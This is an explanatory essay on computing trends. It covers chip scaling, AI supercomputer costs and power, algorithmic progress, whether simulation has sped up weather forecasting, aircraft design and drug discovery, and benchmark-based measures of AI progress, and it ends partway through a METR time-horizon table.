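For decades, smaller transistors made chips denser and faster without making them hotter, a pattern called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If the transistor's length and width both shrink to 0.7 of their old size, it takes up about half the area, C and V each fall to 0.7 of their old values, and f can rise to about 1.4 times its old value. Each transistor then uses roughly half as much power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.48). A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running about 40% faster, without giving off more heat.

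Shrinking transistors stopped allowing higher clock speeds between 2005 and 2007 (The Next Platform, 2019). Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them and overheated the chip. In 2019, few processors ran much above 3.5 billion cycles a second.

Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps less than a faster clock. Doubling the clock speed makes almost any program run twice as fast, but extra cores only speed up work that the program can divide between them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, four cores make it about 3.1 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

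This problem affects AI less than most software. Training a model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share that work at the same time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why AI chips have improved much faster than general-purpose processors.

AI can also gain speed by using less precise numbers. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits, while AI developers train models with 16 or even 8. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the American supercomputer El Capitan at 1.7 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic. It reached 16.7 exaflops on a similar test that allows lower precision. A SoftBank machine built from newer AI chips ran 24 times as fast on the lower-precision test as on the 64-bit one. Designers can reduce precision only a few more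 times, because few bits are left to remove.

Shrinking transistors no longer reliably makes them much cheaper. A transistor's cost is the price of a finished silicon wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new process fits 60% more transistors on a wafer that costs 60% more, each transistor costs the same as before. Wafer prices have risen steeply in recent generations, so buyers now gain less than density figures suggest.

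Energy use per operation is still falling for AI. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers did 34% more operations per watt each year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. But efficiency gains in 64-bit arithmetic have nearly stopped. By the figures Pilz and colleagues cite, the most efficient supercomputer went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a rise of 31% a year. The June 2026 leader reached 73 billion, a rise of only about 4% a year since 2023. A likely reason is that chip designers now focus on the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies pay for.

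### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It added up the computing power of 24 kinds of AI chip sold in each quarter and divided the total by what buyers had spent on them. It measured computing power as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not by itself count as progress.

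Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader Nvidia. The longer record doesn't support the dramatic acceleration that 2025 alone would suggest. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is again growth of about 49% a year.

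A chip's price also includes the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. This is partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore make AI computing cheaper without any advance in technology, and a shortage could hide a real advance by raising prices.

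### Supercomputers for science

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Its longest-running trends have slowed. eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* reports that the speed of the last-place machine grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that, reaching 204 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in late 2015. By November 2026 a machine needed 2,857 teraflops to make the list, which works out to growth of 27% a year since 2015.

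Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines began to slow later, in 2013. Erich Strohmaier, who helps compile the list, attributes both slowdowns to the end of Dennard scaling and the delay to differences in who buys the machines. Companies own most of those near the bottom of the list, and when faster chips stopped arriving, they bought less performance or put off buying. National laboratories have steady budgets, so for several years they could save up for bigger machines.

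Rising electricity use made it harder to keep doing that. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) notes that the highest power draw of any machine on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to nearly 18 in 2017. China's LineShine, which has been the fastest machine since June 2026, draws 42 megawatts.

The latest slowdown has a different cause. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying so much memory and other hardware that scientific centres struggle to get any, and that the TOP500 list's organisers do not blame slower technology. TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems on the November list, by far the fewest ever, and the ten fastest had not changed since June. Total speed rose 4.4% in those six months to 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).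 That was still 31% more than the 14.99 exaflops of a year earlier.

The list also leaves out many machines. Owners choose whether to submit them, and most AI companies don't, because running the test takes time away from paying work. Pilz and colleagues add that Chinese owners stopped reporting new machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. LineShine is an exception. The list is still a fair guide to the computing that scientists in most countries can use, but a poor guide to how much exists.

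Scientists may gain even less than these speeds suggest. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test in which the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, as it does in many scientific simulations. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) on HPCG, about 1% of its speed on the main test. Japan's Fugaku, ninth on the main list, ranks third on HPCG with 16 petaflops. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on the main test but less than 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

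### AI supercomputers and who pays for them

Pilz and colleagues compiled a separate record for AI from company announcements, news reports and existing databases. They fitted trends to 57 machines that opened between 2019 and 2025, each among the world's ten fastest for AI at the time. The table gives their figures for the fastest machine at the start and end of that period, and what the trends would imply for 2030.

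| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | 2030, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 9,000 megawatts |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Across the 57 machines, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips in each machine and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold. Faster chips also cost more, so total hardware cost rose faster than the number of chips, at 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by 2.5 / 1.9, or about 1.3-fold, a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for ln(1.9) / ln(2.5), or 70%, of the growth in performance, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

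The share looks even larger when we compare Summit with Colossus. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit but cost 35 times as much, so a dollar bought only 1.6 times the performance after nearly six years. However, Summit was a government project, and governments often get large discounts. The cost figures are also rough: Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

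Training compute has grown faster than machine performance. The performance of company machines, each measured at the precision where it is fastest, grew about 3-fold a year. Developers also extended the largest training runs 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold a year, which matches an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite for growth in training compute between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that training compute grows 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. By the same logarithmic method, spending accounts for 78% of that growth in compute.

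### Better algorithms

A better algorithm, or method of calculation, can do the same job in fewer steps on the same hardware. The speedup often depends on the size of the job. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to handle n items, and a new one needs n × log₂(n). The new method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used textbooks and research papers to trace the progress of more than a hundred families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving one kind of problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, so well-known success stories are a poor guide to algorithms in general. However, 14% had improved so much that they could solve some problems that faster hardware alone would never have made practical to solve. For moderate to large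 problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. Another estimate is about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. In a 2025 LessWrong post, Aaron Scher estimated a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold.

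These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catching up, or how much compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. That is easier than getting there first, because a later developer knows which methods worked and can train a small model on a large model's answers. Fast catching up therefore doesn't mean that the best models would improve equally fast on a fixed amount of compute.

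Estimates also depend on the test used. Developers now do much of their work after a model has learned to predict text, training it to follow instructions and reason through problems. This can raise benchmark scores a lot while barely changing how well the model predicts text. If some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, as in the n² example above, no single yearly rate is right for both. Data are also limited because leading companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use.

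The uncertainty carries over to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold, and 300-fold if it improves 60-fold. Forecasts based on effective compute can therefore differ enormously even when they use the same hardware data.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

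Prices are another way to measure efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If chips give 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, they explain only a small part of this, and a yearly fall by a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 remains. Better methods probably account for much of the remainder, which would fit the lower estimates of algorithmic efficiency. But the remainder also includes any cuts in profit margins, and it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

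Using the best AI can stay expensive even as the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and newer models often use far more tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a short answer. If the price per token falls 10-fold but the model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

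Long tasks use disproportionately many tokens. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, typically has to reread everything it has done so far before each new step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step task involves reading 55,000 tokens, while a 100-step task involves reading about 5 million, over 90 times as many. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the increase in cost but doesn't eliminate it. Failed attempts also add to the cost. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, each finished task costs, on average, four times as much as a single attempt.

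### Power, memory and money

Few computing trends are speeding up. Clock speeds have stalled, scientific supercomputers are improving more slowly than before 2008, and AI chips have improved in value for money at about the same average rate since 2016. Growth in training compute may have sped up a little, from about 4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds to 5-fold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Growth in AI hardware has slowed in percentage terms. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023.

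Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the first serious limit. Performance has grown much faster than energy efficiency, so the leading machines' power needs have doubled every year. If that trend continues, the largest machine would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could get around this limit by spreading one training run over several sites, as some reportedly already do.

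So far, power supply has not stopped growth from exceeding the trend. Pilz and colleagues projected a system equivalent to one million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, in June 2027. By November 2026, Epoch AI already put the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis at 1.5 million, although it may calculate equivalents slightly differently. Epoch AI also finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

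Chips can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data, so adding more arithmetic units does not always make a program faster. Memory chips are also in short supply, as the latest TOP500 list illustrates. If AI companies outbid everyone else for memory, AI computing can keep growing quickly while other computing grows more slowly.

Longer training runs cannot keep adding to the growth in training compute for many more years. If the length of runs keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest run in 2030 will last 16 months, and the methods and chips it started with would be out of date by the time it ended.

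Money may be the hardest limit to overcome because spending has driven most of the growth. Pilz and colleagues think a $200 billion machine is possible by 2030, given that Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft each planned to spend roughly $80–100 billion on infrastructure in 2025. But if the cost of training keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run now would have to spend about $525 billion on a run in five years. Spending can rise that fast only if AI earns enough to justify it. If spending levelled off and training runs got no longer, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, doubling about every 20 months instead of every five.

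## Does computer simulation speed up science?

Cheaper computing can speed up science mainly through simulation. A simulation is a program that calculates how a system will behave from rules about how its parts behave. To simulate the air around a wing, engineers divide the space into small cells and use the equations of fluid motion to calculate how the air's pressure and speed change in each cell from one instant to the next. Weather forecasters and aircraft designers now do much of their work with such programs. In drug research, however, the cost of developing each new drug kept rising even as computing power grew enormously.

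### What simulation adds to research

A simulation can replace an experiment that is slow or expensive. It can also model conditions that no laboratory can create, such as the inside of a star or the climate of the next century. Often, though, researchers use simulation to choose which experiments to run. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible designs would work, and a laboratory can test only 50. If it picks the 50 at random, it will find 0.5 working designs on average. If a simulation puts eight of the ten good designs in its top 50, the laboratory will find eight, or 16 times as many. If a poor simulation puts only one there, the gain is just twofold, however fast the computer runs.

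The benefit therefore depends on how well the simulation matches reality. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) gives the standard engineering definitions for computed airflow. Verification is checking that a program correctly implements its developers' model. Validation is determining how accurately that model represents the real world for its intended use. A program can solve its equations perfectly and still be wrong if the equations leave something out. It can also be accurate enough for a plane's normal cruise but useless for a steep dive.

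Validating a simulation requires experiments, which have errors too. The walls of a wind tunnel disturb the air, and engineers can only partly correct for this. In real flight, they cannot measure the forces directly, so they infer them from evidence such as fuel burn. Tinoco, who worked at Boeing, describes a team that struggled for nearly a year to match test data on the position of a shock wave. The position was so sensitive to the exact speed and angle of the air that close agreement was never likely.

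When a simulation is too slow, researchers can train a neural network to imitate it. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Researchers run the simulator many times, then use those runs to train the network to predict the results directly from the inputs. The trained network can produce results far faster than the simulator, but generating the examples also takes computing time. If training requires 10,000 simulator runs, the network saves no computing time until researchers need more than 10,000 results. The network also reproduces the simulator's errors, and it may fail in conditions unlike its examples.

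### Steady gains from exponentially more computing

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how much computing has improved results in five fields. For each field, the paper collects records of systems' performance and the computing power they used. It then fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase in computing counts as an equal step.

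| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
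| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In each field, steady improvement took exponentially more computing. The American weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. Its typical error for a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grew by only 27% a year, the recent pace at the bottom of the TOP500 list, the next third of a degree would take nearly ten years. If computing stopped getting cheaper, each further third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the last.

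Thompson and colleagues also fitted a standard economic equation, in which a percentage increase in an input produces a percentage increase in output. Doubling computing power improved performance by only about 1% to 8%. The estimates they cite for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, imply that doubling it would raise national output by 19% to 32%. Computing power still contributed a great deal because it doubled so often.

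The shares of variation in the table are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. Performance and computing power both rose steadily for decades, and any two quantities that do this will be closely correlated. In weather forecasting, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so it would predict forecast errors about as well as computing power does. Satellites and mathematical methods also improved over this period, and the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of computing. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that computing's share includes the contribution of the new algorithms needed to use it.

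Thompson and colleagues argue that the effect is nevertheless causal. NOAA tests whether more computing would help by letting a calculation run for two hours instead of one and comparing the forecasts. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would be unlikely to do without good reason. This is convincing evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened without it. In chess, at least, better methods seem to matter far more than the remaining 12% suggests. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop processor could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him in the late 1990s, used far more computing power.

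Some of the other results are fragile. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers on protein structure but found usable computing figures for only five systems, two of them versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. For oil, they meant to study four companies but had good enough data only for BP. Their estimates for BP also look implausible together. Growth in computing would have raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points a year, while running out of easy sites would have lowered it by 14. Because BP's computing grew so steadily, the two effects are hard to separate in the data.

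The finding also depends on measuring skill in Elo points. A 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to odds of ten to one, so gaining 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. Measured in odds, ten times the computing brings a roughly fourfold improvement instead of a fixed addition. Chess and Go are also unusually easy to simulate. Their rules are known exactly, so looking further ahead cannot introduce errors from a mistaken model of the world.

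### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting comes closest to this ideal. Physicists know the equations of the atmosphere well, and forecasters can compare each prediction with the weather that follows. Bauer et al. (2015) report that the skill of forecasts three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade over the previous 40 years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives the same rate and likens the one-week forecasts of 2020 to the three-day forecasts of 1980.

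Measured in days of useful forecast, progress has been steady but has not accelerated. NOAA's computing grew about 60-fold per decade, so if other centres expanded at a similar rate, each extra day took about 60 times as much computing as the one before. Much of that computing goes into finer detail. Thompson and colleagues report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used grid cells 210 km wide in 1979 and 9 km wide in 2016. Halving cell size in all three dimensions requires about eight times as much computing. Forecasters would like cells 1 km wide, which would show the effects of mountain ranges more accurately but take about 2,000 times as much computing.

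Even with finer cells, small errors in the starting conditions can grow into large errors in the forecast. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points to see how much the results vary. This set of forecasts, called an ensemble, can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100.

Learned models have recently improved weather forecasts without bigger simulations. ECMWF began its machine learning project in June 2023, according to Chantry (2026), and made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational 20 months later. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS outperformed the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. An ensemble version, which makes 51 forecasts at a time, followed in July 2025. It runs more than ten times as fast as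 the physics-based system, but at a lower resolution.

These gains have persisted in use. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range forecast errors were 5–15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables. NOAA's three-day forecast error fell by about 1.5% a year between 1972 and 2017. At that rate, an improvement of this size would have taken roughly four to eleven years. The comparison is rough because the two records cover different regions and variables.

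AIFS can be more accurate than the physics-based model because it learns from past weather as well as from physics. A network that only imitated that model would have no obvious way to surpass it. AIFS trains mainly on ERA5, which combines observations with a physical model and, as Pinnington (2026) notes, covers more than 50 years. Its forecasts therefore depend on decades of earlier simulation.

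They also depend on simulation every day. ECMWF still uses physics-based methods to combine the latest observations into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and AIFS starts from that estimate. Pinnington describes work on forecasting directly from observations, which could remove this step. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports much better rain forecasts after developers restricted the network's outputs to physically possible values. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe an upgrade that adds ocean waves and more information about the land surface and the stratosphere.

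### Aircraft and wind tunnels

A much-cited example of simulation replacing experiments comes from Boeing. In 1980 it tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to settle the design of the 767. About 25 years later it tested 11 for the 787, according to *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (Garrett, 2006), given to a US Senate subcommittee. Garrett, who was responsible for the performance of Boeing's airliners, said that the 11 wings took fewer people and less time to design, and that the tunnel results matched the predictions. Boeing's computing resources grew 89-fold between 1996 and 2005.

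The number of wings fell by 86%, but wind-tunnel testing fell by only about 50%, according to Doug Ball, one of Boeing's chief engineers, quoted in the Council on Competitiveness's *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). On those figures, each wing got about three and a half times as much testing as before. (Ball also counted seven wings on recent models instead of 11.) Simulation had removed the weaker designs, but engineers still had to study the remaining ones in detail.

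One reason is that some airflow is very hard to compute. Air follows the wing's surface fairly smoothly in normal cruise, but in extreme conditions it can break away into turbulence, which engineers call separated flow. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications* (2011) estimates that accurately simulating such flow on a fixed grid would take about 10^21 points. That would require a computer more than a thousand trillion times as powerful as Jaguar, the laboratory's supercomputer at the time. A grid that adapts to the flow, with small cells only where needed, could reduce the number to 10^7 or 10^8 points. If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, as it recently has for AI chips, hardware alone would take about 75 years to provide a 10^13-fold gain.

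Even programs that engineers consider validated can disagree about separated flow. In one exercise that Tinoco describes, several teams predicted how a small fairing, a smooth cover where the wing joins the body, would change drag, and their answers varied widely. Boeing's engineers set aside the predictions with suspiciously large regions of separated flow and presented the rest in June 2006. NASA tested the design in a wind tunnel in October 2007, and the results confirmed the remaining predictions. Simulation can thus predict an experiment more than a year in advance, but the engineers needed experience with real wings to know which predictions to discard.

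Boeing also used simulation to build better aircraft, which doesn't necessarily make development faster. Tinoco says "desperation" drove its engineers to rely on computed airflow, because the old method of cutting a shape and testing it no longer met their drag targets. Ball recalled that Boeing could examine six or seven load cases (combinations of forces on the structure) when it designed the 707, and thousands by 2009. Checking more cases improves the design, but it can take up all the time that faster calculation saves.

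Garrett hoped that more computing would cut the design cycle from 18 months to six or less and reduce the number of wings tested to two or three. But airflow simulation could not have prevented the problem that delayed the 787. Its wing failed a structural test when layers of the composite material separated, according to Aerospace Testing International. The plane first flew in December 2009, about 18 months later than Boeing had planned before the failure.

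### Eroom's law in drug discovery

Drug companies use computers to model molecules, search for compounds that might bind to a target in the body and analyse experimental results. Research tools have become much cheaper. Scannell notes that their efficiency gains resembled those of computer chips, and that DNA sequencing improved even faster. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold by 2010. In 2012 he and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

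Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reports their paper's finding that new drugs per dollar had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. At that rate, there would be 6.7 halvings in sixty years, which matches the hundredfold fall. By 2010, the average research cost of a new drug was $2.17 billion, including failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. These figures predate the recent advances in machine learning, so they don't show whether the decline has continued.

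The decline has several likely causes, and Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, summarises three from the 2012 paper. A new drug must improve on the drugs doctors already have, and these keep getting better. Regulators have become stricter. Companies have moved towards testing compounds against single molecular targets, although scientists still understand many diseases poorly. Only this last cause concerns the method of discovery. The first means that a count of new drugs understates progress, since inventing a useful heart drug is harder when good ones already exist.

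If most drug candidates fail in human trials, accurately predicting which ones will work in patients would save more money than making candidates cheaper to find. Suppose a company spends $20 million to find each candidate and $80 million to test it in people, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion. If computers made finding candidates free, the cost would drop to $800 million. If a better model doubled the success rate and changed nothing else, the cost would drop to $500 million.

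Simulation results still have to be validated. A simulation may correctly predict that a compound binds tightly to a protein, but blocking that protein may not cure the disease. In that case, screening a million compounds instead of a thousand produces more candidates that fit the model but fail in patients. Engineers can check a simulated wing in a wind tunnel within months, but a drug company may wait years for a clinical trial to show whether its theory of a disease was right.

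Eroom's law shows that faster and cheaper research tools do not automatically lead to faster progress. Computing may still have helped drug research, since the cost of each drug might have risen even faster without it.

### Do universities with supercomputers produce more research?

Another way to test the claim is to compare researchers with and without access to powerful computers. In *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2015) compared how efficiently universities with and without a machine on the TOP500 list turned their resources into research and other outputs.

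HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that the largest effect was in chemistry, where departments with a high-performance computer were twice as efficient as those without one. The advantage was 35% in civil engineering and smaller in physics. Apon and colleagues found no benefit in computer science, economics or English, and mixed results in biology.

The pattern in chemistry and engineering makes sense, since both fields rely heavily on simulation. But the study also found a benefit in history, where few researchers need a supercomputer. That benefit more likely arises because universities that can afford a supercomputer differ in other ways, such as having more money, better libraries or stronger researchers. If these differences raise output in history, they may also explain part of the advantage in chemistry.

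An earlier study by Apon's group avoids some of this problem by comparing each university with its own past. University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that universities that invested in a TOP500 machine then published more papers and won more funding from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science. Both fell after two years if the university did not keep investing. Permanent differences in quality between universities could not produce this pattern, but recent hiring could. A university that has just hired several successful scientists may buy them a supercomputer, and their arrival would raise its funding and publications even without the machine.

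Such studies also cannot show that science as a whole moves faster. Grants are limited, so one university's supercomputer may help it win money that would otherwise have gone to another university. Paper counts also do not measure how much the papers contribute to knowledge. A fairer test would assign computing time by lottery among the researchers who applied for it, then compare what the winners and losers discovered over several years.

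### How much of the work can a computer speed up?

Amdahl's law helps explain why simulation has helped some fields so much more than others. Named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, it is the rule that limits how much extra processor cores can speed up a program, and it applies to research projects too. If simulation makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes this many times faster:

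1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If simulation makes 40% of a project 100 times faster, a project that took 100 days would take 60.4 days, with 60 for the unchanged work and 0.4 for the rest. The whole project would be only about 1.66 times as fast. A further tenfold increase in computing speed would save less than nine hours.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, if that share runs 10 times faster | If it runs 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
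|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.66 times | 1.67 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Weather forecasting belongs near the bottom of the table. Once observations arrive, nearly all the work of producing a forecast is calculation. But forecasters have a fixed deadline, so they have used most of the extra computing to make forecasts more accurate instead of issuing them sooner.

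If Boeing achieved Garrett's target of cutting an 18-month design cycle to six months, a six-year aircraft programme would take five years, making it 1.2 times as fast. Drug development is also limited by work outside the computer. If trials and approval took two-thirds of the time, instant results in everything before them would make the process at most 1.5 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, which is not always true of research. A good simulation can shorten the slow part by preventing failed experiments. A team that needs five experiments instead of ten spends half as much time in the laboratory, even though each experiment takes as long as before. A poor simulation can lengthen the slow part by producing many promising candidates that someone then has to test. Simulation can also let researchers start a project that was impossible before, in which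 case there is no earlier time to compare it with.

Simulation has sped up work or improved results mainly in fields where scientists know the equations, can check predictions quickly and spend much of their time on tasks a computer can take over. Weather forecasting meets all these conditions. Aircraft design meets them for normal flight, but not when the airflow separates from the aircraft's surface. Drug discovery meets them for parts of the chemistry, but how a patient's body will respond is harder to predict and slower to check. More computing can make the chemical calculations faster and more detailed, but it cannot make up for missing knowledge of the disease.

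## Is AI improving faster than it used to?

Most tests of released models show that the best ones have improved faster since 2024 than before, at least in programming and mathematics. There is much less evidence that the pace is still rising. Developers increase the training compute of leading models about 5-fold a year, but that growth does not show how fast the models improve.

### How the ECI joins many tests

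Epoch AI notes that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's range within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

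The Epoch Capabilities Index puts such results on one scale, using this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If D is 140 and α is 0.15, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 should score about 18%, 50% and 82%.

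Epoch AI estimated all these values together from 1,123 results covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Models from 2023 and 2025 may have no useful benchmark in common, but models released in between have been tested on both easier and harder benchmarks, and their scores connect the two sets. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

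To see whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 scores that set a new record up to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024, and the top score rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. With so few scores, the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines beat a single line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion.

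Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The slower rate is lower than in the first analysis partly because its line starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out the jump of about 7 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and includes the next 13 months, when the record rose by only 1.4 points.

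### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. METR times skilled people on the tasks and has each model attempt them, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

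Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three benchmarks because no existing one was both easy enough for the earliest models and hard enough for recent ones. One consists of 66 single steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

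The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The GPT-2 figure comes from Epoch AI's copy of METR's original data, and the others come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | about 2 seconds | – |
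| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |

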